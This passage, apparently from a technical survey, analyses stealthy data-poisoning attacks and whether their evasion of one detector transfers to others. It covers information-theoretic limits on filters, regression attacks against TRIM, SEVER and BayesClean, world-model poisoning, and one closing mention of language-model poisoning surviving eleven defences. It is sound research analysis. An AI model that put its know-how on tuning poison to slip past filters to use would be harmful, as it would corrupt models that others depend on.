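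Yang and colleagues assume that the defender inserts only the most unusual of the attacker's candidates, and that every inserted sample is poison. They therefore do not test whether the poison would be selected in practice, when genuine new programs would compete for the same places. On Androzoo, a collection of Android apps, the attacker had about 4,095 harmless programs, and the largest experiment inserted 4,000 of them, so almost every candidate got in whether or not it looked unusual.

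The poison also contributed less than the success rates suggest. On Bodmas, a set of malicious and harmless files, the classifier labelled all the triggered malware as benign after training on 100 poisoning samples. But the same trigger, at full strength, also fooled a classifier trained without poison every time. The poison had a clearer effect when the trigger was weaker. On Androzoo, when the attacker could change only 50 features, 4,000 poisoning samples raised the success rate against the classifier alone from 72.1% to 87.8%.

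More poison sometimes made the whole attack less successful when the drift detector used an autoencoder. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder must keep the poisoned programs distinguishable to reconstruct them, but has limited room near the centre of the benign class. It therefore learns to place programs with the trigger further from the centre, where triggered malware looks unusual and attracts an analyst's attention.

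Their measurements fit this explanation only in some cases. In one Bodmas experiment with a small autoencoder, the attacker computed the trigger with a surrogate autoencoder of the same design, and the average distance from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoning samples increased from 100 to 1,000. When the attacker used a surrogate classifier instead, the distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. With a larger autoencoder, the distance was lower at 1,000 samples than at 100 for all three kinds of surrogate, so crowding near the benign centre cannot be the whole explanation.

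## Whether evasion transfers to detectors the attacker did not train against

An attacker usually has to guess which detector the defender uses. Some poison has evaded detectors it was not designed against. Koh and colleagues' poison got past nearest-neighbour and SVD detectors that they never directly optimized against. pGAN's generator learned to make digits by fooling a discriminator, and those digits passed a nearest-neighbour filter. There is also a general argument for transfer. A perfect discriminator would detect any difference between poison and clean data, so poison that fools it should fool every other detector too. Information theory makes this argument exact and shows where it fails.

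### A limit on every filter that judges single points

Write $p_c$ for the probability density of clean points and $p_p$ for that of the poison. The best possible discriminator outputs $p_c/(p_c+p_p)$. Putting this into the objective of a generative adversarial network gives

$$
\max_D V=-2\ln 2+2\,\text{JSD}(p_p,p_c),\qquad
\text{JSD}=\tfrac12\text{KL}(p_p\Vert m)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(p_c\Vert m),\quad m=\tfrac12(p_p+p_c).
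$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(p\Vert q)$ is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over points drawn from $p$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of $\text{KL}(p\Vert m)$ and $\text{KL}(q\Vert m)$, where $m=(p+q)/2$. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when the two distributions are identical and $\ln 2\approx0.69$ when they do not overlap. An attacker with an ideal discriminator could calculate the JSD from the discriminator's loss.

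Filters depend more directly on the total variation $d$ between the clean and poison distributions. Sason (2015), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences*, defines total variation as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A detector that tests points one at a time rejects every point in some region. The probability that a clean point falls there is the false positive rate, and the probability that a poison point does is the catch rate. So the catch rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most $d$, whatever the detector measures.

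Pinsker's inequality, $d\le\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, connects the two quantities. *Generative Modeling of Turbulence* (2021), a paper on fluid flow, contains a short proof that applies it to each distribution's distance from the midpoint. In the conventions used here, the result is

$$
d\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\text{KL}(p_p\Vert m)}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\text{KL}(p_c\Vert m)}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\text{JSD}} .
$$

If the divergence is 0.02, then $d$ is at most 0.2, and a detector that rejects 5% of clean points catches at most 25% of the poison. It cannot actually reach 25%, because reducing each point to "accept" or "reject" cannot increase the divergence, and rejection rates of 5% and 25% have a divergence of 0.042. The highest catch rate compatible with 0.02 is about 17%.

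Sason gives the exact relation between the two quantities, which in the same notation is

$$
\text{JSD}\ge\tfrac12\big[(1-d)\ln(1-d)+(1+d)\ln(1+d)\big].
$$

The square-root formula and the exact relation give nearly the same limit on total variation when the divergence is small. At a divergence of 0.02, the limits are 0.2 and 0.199. At 0.5, the square-root formula gives 1, which is no limit, while the exact relation gives 0.90.

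### A real discriminator can miss the difference

Any actual discriminator does no better than the ideal one, so its objective gives a lower bound on the divergence, but the attacker needs an upper bound. For example, a discriminator that always outputs one half gives an estimate of zero, however much the poison differs from clean data. An attacker can also overestimate the divergence by measuring the loss on the discriminator's training examples, because a network that has memorized those examples separates them better than it would separate new ones.

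For example, suppose clean digit images are stored as whole-number grey levels, but the generator outputs arbitrary decimals and the discriminator uses only shapes. The poisoned images may look identical to the clean ones, but a defender who checked for whole numbers would catch all the poison without rejecting any clean image, so the true divergence is at its maximum. The attacker must notice this difference before removing it by rounding.

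A discriminator can also miss changes in how features occur together. Mohus and colleagues note that there is no standard measure of how stealthy poison is, and propose ranking attacks by what a detector must examine. Level 0 attacks change the number of examples, level 1 attacks change how one feature is distributed, and level 2 attacks change how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. In the earlier portrait example, the attacker raised the correlation between smiling and wearing glasses from 0 to 0.2. The total variation between the edited collection and the original is 0.1, but a discriminator that scored smiles and glasses separately would find no difference.

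A large divergence does not guarantee that a defender will find the difference either. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), a study of poisoned documents that a language model retrieves when answering questions, argues that successful attacks must have an unusual influence on the answer and so leave traces. It leaves open whether an attacker could make the traces take too much computation to find. Koh and colleagues' poison shows that an attacker does not need to do this to evade weak filters. The poison sits in a few small regions that contain almost no clean data, so its total variation from the clean data is close to 1, yet it evaded five detectors. Evading some detectors is therefore poor evidence that the divergence is small.

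### Poison has to differ from clean data to do harm

If poison had exactly the clean distribution, features and labels included, adding it would amount to collecting more data. The total variation distance $d$ between the poison and clean distributions limits both detection and harm. Suppose poison makes up a share $f$ of a large training set, the loss on any point lies between 0 and $B$, and the defender finds the model with the lowest average loss. The poison can then change the average loss of any model by at most $fdB$, so the loss of the defender's model on clean data exceeds the lowest possible by at most $2fdB$. With 3% poison, $d=0.2$ and $B=1$, the excess is at most 0.012.

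The ceiling is less reassuring for common losses. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few extreme points can have an effect far out of proportion to their number. A small rise in loss can also go with a larger rise in test error. The ceiling still shows what the attacker gives up by keeping the divergence tiny.

In the earlier example of generated fives, the total variation was 0.65 when 70% of the poison and 5% of genuine fives looked partly like threes. A filter that rejects every three-like image reaches this limit. When the generator trained with little poison in the mixture, only 6% of its fives were three-like and the total variation was 0.01. No filter on single points could usefully detect that poison, but the poison was barely different from ordinary fives. An attacker who wants to do damage has to make the poison differ detectably from clean data, and whether the defender's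 detector catches the difference depends on what it measures.

### Many points together, and where they came from

The limit covers a detector that judges each point separately against a fixed region, but a detector that judges points in groups can do better. Suppose 40% of clean points and 60% of poisoned points have some feature. The total variation is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.02, as in the first example, so the feature is weak evidence about any single point. Now suppose the defender receives 100 points from one supplier and knows that they are either all clean or all poisoned. Clean batches contain about 40 points with the feature and poisoned ones about 60, with a standard deviation of about 5. Guessing "poisoned" when the count is above 50 is right about 98% of the time.

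Detecting poison by testing points together is much harder when the poisoned points are mixed with clean ones. Adding 30 poisoned points to 1,000 clean ones raises the share with the feature from 40% to 40.6%, well within chance variation. At the same proportions, the dataset would need about 28,000 points for the shift to reach two standard deviations, and the defender would have to know the clean share very accurately. Testing points together helps most when the defender can sort them into groups that are mostly clean or mostly poisoned. Sun and colleagues' consistency defence does this by comparing the models each client returns over many rounds.

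Many ordinary filters are also, in effect, joint tests. A nearest-neighbour detector fitted to the poisoned set scores each point partly by the other poisoned points, so the limit does not strictly apply to it. Those other points can make a point look more suspicious, as with a rule that deletes near-duplicates, or less suspicious, as in Koh and colleagues' clusters.

The limit also does not cover records of source and time, because the discriminator never receives them. If 300 poisoned reviews are individually perfect but all come from accounts opened on the same night, a defender who checks opening dates can remove them all. An attacker can spread the reviews over older accounts, but that takes more effort than adjusting the text, and training against the discriminator would not show the attacker that it is necessary.

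### Two poisoned points and three unfamiliar detectors

Frederickson and colleagues ran an early direct test of transfer. They repeated their first experiment on the same three datasets, scoring two poisoning points among 40 clean examples, but kept each poisoning point within a distance of 1 from its nearest clean example. One of the four detectors used the same nearest-neighbour distance as the attacker. The attack did not use the other three, which were a one-class SVM, an isolation forest and the local outlier factor.

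Frederickson and colleagues report that in almost every case the poison no longer had the highest outlier score, and that in most cases its score was much lower. They conclude that the detectors would probably not have removed it. This is weak evidence of transfer to three detectors that define outliers differently.

The published results are plots of sorted scores and include no catch rates. With 40 clean points, the false positive rate can only change in steps of 2.5%. A poisoning point with the third-highest score would count as a success in this experiment, but the two clean points above it are 5% of the clean data, so a filter with a 5% false positive rate would come close to removing it.

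The distance limit was also very strict on some of the data. The researchers rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1. In the congressional voting records, a yes-or-no vote has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 before rescaling, so changing one vote moves a record by at least 2 units. A point within 1 unit of a genuine record is at most half a vote away from it, and any detector that uses only features should accept such a near copy. The experiment did not measure how much damage the poison did on these three datasets, so the attack may have evaded the unfamiliar detectors by becoming almost harmless.

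All four detectors also ignore labels and score each point by how isolated it is. A detector that uses labels, such as one based on distance to the class centroid, would have been a more demanding test. Frederickson and colleagues list testing other pairings of attacker's penalty and defender's detector as future work.

### Regression attacks against an unknown defence

The 2026 regression experiments are much larger. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and used the same penalty throughout. The defender used one of three methods:

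- *TRIM* fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits, and repeats.
- *SEVER* computes how strongly each point pulls on the model's parameters (its gradient), finds the main direction in which these pulls vary, and removes the points that stand out along it.
- *Huber regression* removes nothing. It replaces the squared error with a loss that grows only in proportion to large errors, so outliers have less influence.

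Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked linear models on four datasets: interest rates on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. They also attacked small neural networks on the first two. Poison made up 0 to 45% of the training set, and they averaged results over ten random splits of the data. The settings described below are evasion weights of 0, 0.7 and 0.9.

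Without a defence, more evasion meant less damage on every dataset, and poisoning harmed the neural networks more than the linear models. The defences did not reliably help even at an evasion weight of 0. Some reduced the error when poison made up less than about 15% of the data but increased it above that. Huber regression did badly at every evasion weight on every dataset except Appliances. At a weight of 0.9, the linear models had a higher error with most defences than with none. Results for the neural networks were similar, though on the loan data the defences helped them less than they helped the linear models.

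These failures come from both evasion and a badly set filter. Most of the defences that remove points need to know in advance how many to remove, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set them to reject 40% whatever the true amount of poison. With 10% poison, this discards at least a third of the clean data. They acknowledge that a wrong guess can hurt a model trained on poisoned or clean data. They do not report what share of the poison each defence removed, so a reader cannot tell how much of the harm came from poison that got through and how much from discarded clean data.

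The defence gain, the percentage by which a defence lowers the error, can also be misleading because it is relative to the unfiltered error. If a filter adds 0.01 to the error, the gain is −10% when the unfiltered error was 0.10 and −50% when it was 0.02. Stealthy poison does less damage, so the unfiltered error is smaller and the same increase from a filter looks worse.

In one experiment on synthetic data with a single feature, TRIM had the exact number of poisoned points, so its rejection rate was correct. It still missed some of the poison once the poisoned fraction exceeded roughly 24%.

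### How a filter can be worse than none

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain that a large amount of poison drags the model towards itself until the clean points have the larger errors. The estimation of an average shows how this happens. Let clean points have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a share $p$ of the data be poison at position $r$. The fitted average is $pr$. The squared error of the poison is $(1-p)^2r^2$, and the mean squared error of the clean points is $1+p^2r^2$. The poison fits better than the typical clean point whenever

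$$
r^2<\frac{1}{1-2p}.
$$

This allows a distance of 1.12 with 10% poison, 1.58 with 30%, and 3.16 with 45%. The last distance is further out than nearly all clean points.

With 700 clean points and 300 poisoning points at position 1, where the attacker's detection penalty is zero, the unfiltered average is 0.30. TRIM, set to reject 40%, first keeps the 600 points closest to 0.30. Of these, 252 are poison, and the 600 points average about 0.57. On later passes TRIM keeps all 300 poisoning points and only 300 clean ones, and its estimate settles at 0.84. It has removed more than half of the clean data and none of the poison, and its estimate is nearly three times as far from the truth as the unfiltered average.

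### Three defences that measure nearly the same thing

Success against three defences would be strong evidence of transfer if they looked for different things. For linear regression, the gradient of one point's loss is

$$
\nabla_w\,\tfrac12(w^\top x-y)^2=(w^\top x-y)\,x ,
$$

which is the point's error multiplied by its features. SEVER's score is therefore large only if the error is large or the features are extreme, and the attacker's box keeps the features within bounds. TRIM ranks points by the error itself, and Huber regression limits the influence of large errors. The attacker's penalty also depends on errors, measured from the clean regression line. An attacker who keeps the errors ordinary has gone most of the way towards evading all three.

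Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose a penalty of this kind because the leading defences reject points with large losses or gradients. Their attacker knew the family of defence in use but not the specific one. The experiments show that poison transfers within that family, even to defences with quite different algorithms. The experiments give little evidence about whether it would evade a detector that searches for dense clumps in the features, or one that looks for groups of errors with the same sign, which the penalty encourages. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split the data at random, so no defence could use the order in which points arrived. They avoided a split by time because it would have mixed the effect of the poison with natural change in the data.

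### BayesClean and its limits

As a reply to their own attack, the same researchers propose BayesClean. The defender fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible labels for each point instead of a single prediction. The variance of that range is

$$
\sigma_*^2=\hat\beta^{-1}+x^\top\Sigma\,x ,
$$

where $\hat\beta^{-1}$ is the estimated noise in the labels and $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the model's parameters. The defender learns the noise from the data. Poison that does not follow the clean line increases the estimate, so the range widens as the poison grows. Points near the centre of the range pass, those somewhat further out go to an inspector, and those beyond that are rejected. The defender needs neither a trusted set nor a guess at the amount of poison.

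Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared BayesClean with TRIM, SEVER, Proda and DUTI. Proda fits models to many groups of five points and keeps the points that agree with the best model. DUTI relies on a small trusted set, about 3% of the size of the training data. BayesClean was competitive at low poisoning fractions and did better than most of the others once poison exceeded roughly 20 to 30% of the data, even against stealthy attacks. In the synthetic example, it still filtered out the poison at 30%, where TRIM had begun to fail. DUTI also did well overall but did poorly on Boston Housing, where it had only eight trusted points. For neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but they remained harder to defend and some gains were negative.

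The printed rule for BayesClean cannot be quite what the researchers used. It accepts a label $y$ if $|y|\le|\mu_*+c_1\sigma_*|$, where $\mu_*$ is the predicted label. With a prediction of −5, $\sigma_*=1$ and their setting of $c_1=0.5$, it would reject a label of exactly −5. The description implies $|y-\mu_*|\le c_1\sigma_*$ instead. Under that rule, and because the researchers also rejected the points meant for inspection, BayesClean removed every point more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this discards 62% of a clean dataset.

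That strictness may explain much of its success, because the attacker's objective does not penalize a point one standard deviation from the clean line. The table uses the earlier example of 700 clean points and 300 poisoning points at position 1. The third row shows the half-standard-deviation rule, and the last row shows the same rule with a mean and spread taken from trusted data.

| Filter | Poison removed | Clean points removed | Average afterwards (truth: 0) |
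|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |
| TRIM, rejecting 40% | 0% | 57% | 0.84 |
| BayesClean's rule | 100% | 65% | 0.28 |
| Same rule, trusted reference | 100% | 62% | 0.00 |

BayesClean's rule removes all the poison, but the average hardly improves. The poison has already moved the centre of the accepted range to 0.30, so a disproportionate share of the surviving clean points are on the poison's side. The example shows how a detector can have a high catch rate without repairing the model, though the effect may be weaker or stronger in a real regression with many features.

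Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about BayesClean. In the same example, such an attacker could place the 300 points at 0.6 instead of 1. The points would fall just inside the accepted range, which ends at about 0.62, and the average after filtering would be 0.41, compared with 0.18 without a filter. BayesClean's results therefore show how it performs against poison designed for other defences, which gives it the same kind of advantage that the attacker had against TRIM and SEVER.

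### Sequences, sensors and text

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, applied a detection penalty to a different kind of model. A world model predicts what state an environment will be in after an action, and a robot or simulated agent uses the predictions to plan. The attacker alters up to 10% of the 5,000 recorded transitions on which the defender updates the model, changing only the state that followed each action. The attacker minimizes

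$$
(1-\alpha)\big(1-\cos(G_{\text{real}},G_{\text{target}})\big)+\alpha\sum_i\Big(\lVert\tilde s_i'-s_i'\rVert-\lVert P_0(s_i,a_i)-s_i'\rVert\Big)^2 .
$$

The first term aligns the update that the poisoned data would cause, $G_{\text{real}}$, with an update that would produce a harmful model, $G_{\text{target}}$. The second term makes the change from the true next state $s_i'$ to the false one $\tilde s_i'$ about as large as the ordinary prediction error of the original model $P_0$. The evasion weight is $\alpha$.

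The detector adds up prediction errors over a whole sequence of transitions and raises an alarm when the total drifts upwards, so it tests many points together. The researchers tried it on a simulated robot arm pushing an object and a simulated walking figure. The AUC here compares whole sequences, and 0.5 is again chance level.

| Task | Evasion weight | AUC | Poisoned sequences caught | False positive rate |
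|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing arm | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing arm | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Pushing arm | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Walking figure | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Walking figure | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The poison still did harm where the detector had become useless. At a weight of 0.9, the arm's total reward fell by 8%, from 1,784 to 1,641. The walking figure's reward fell from 866 to 521 in one set of tests, although results varied greatly between episodes. When the defender used TRIM to discard 20% of the transitions, the reward fell further, to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM removed clean transitions, as it did in the regression experiments.

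This is a weak test of transfer because the detector measures errors against $P_0$, the same original model that appears in the attacker's penalty. TRIM also ranked transitions by their error under a reference model. An independently trained reference model, or a detector that checked something other than the size of the error, would have been a stricter test. The walking-figure results also come from only ten clean and ten poisoned sequences. Hu and colleagues say that their results do not rule out stronger detectors.

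*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) measures what happens when an attacker has a surrogate detector instead of the real one, though this attacker alters some of a system's sensor readings, not its training data. On a hydraulic system, an attacker with full knowledge caused a median harm of 0.155 on a standardized scale. With a surrogate detector and surrogate model of the same design as the real ones, the harm was between 0.058 and 0.156, and the median effect on the real detector's score stayed below one millionth. With a surrogate of a different design, the harm was 0.089 and the effect on the score rose to 17 millionths, which is still tiny. The scores are linear approximations. Both detectors flag readings that depart from a prediction, so this too is transfer within one family of detectors.

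For language models, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. They recommend also checking where data came from and auditing the trained model.
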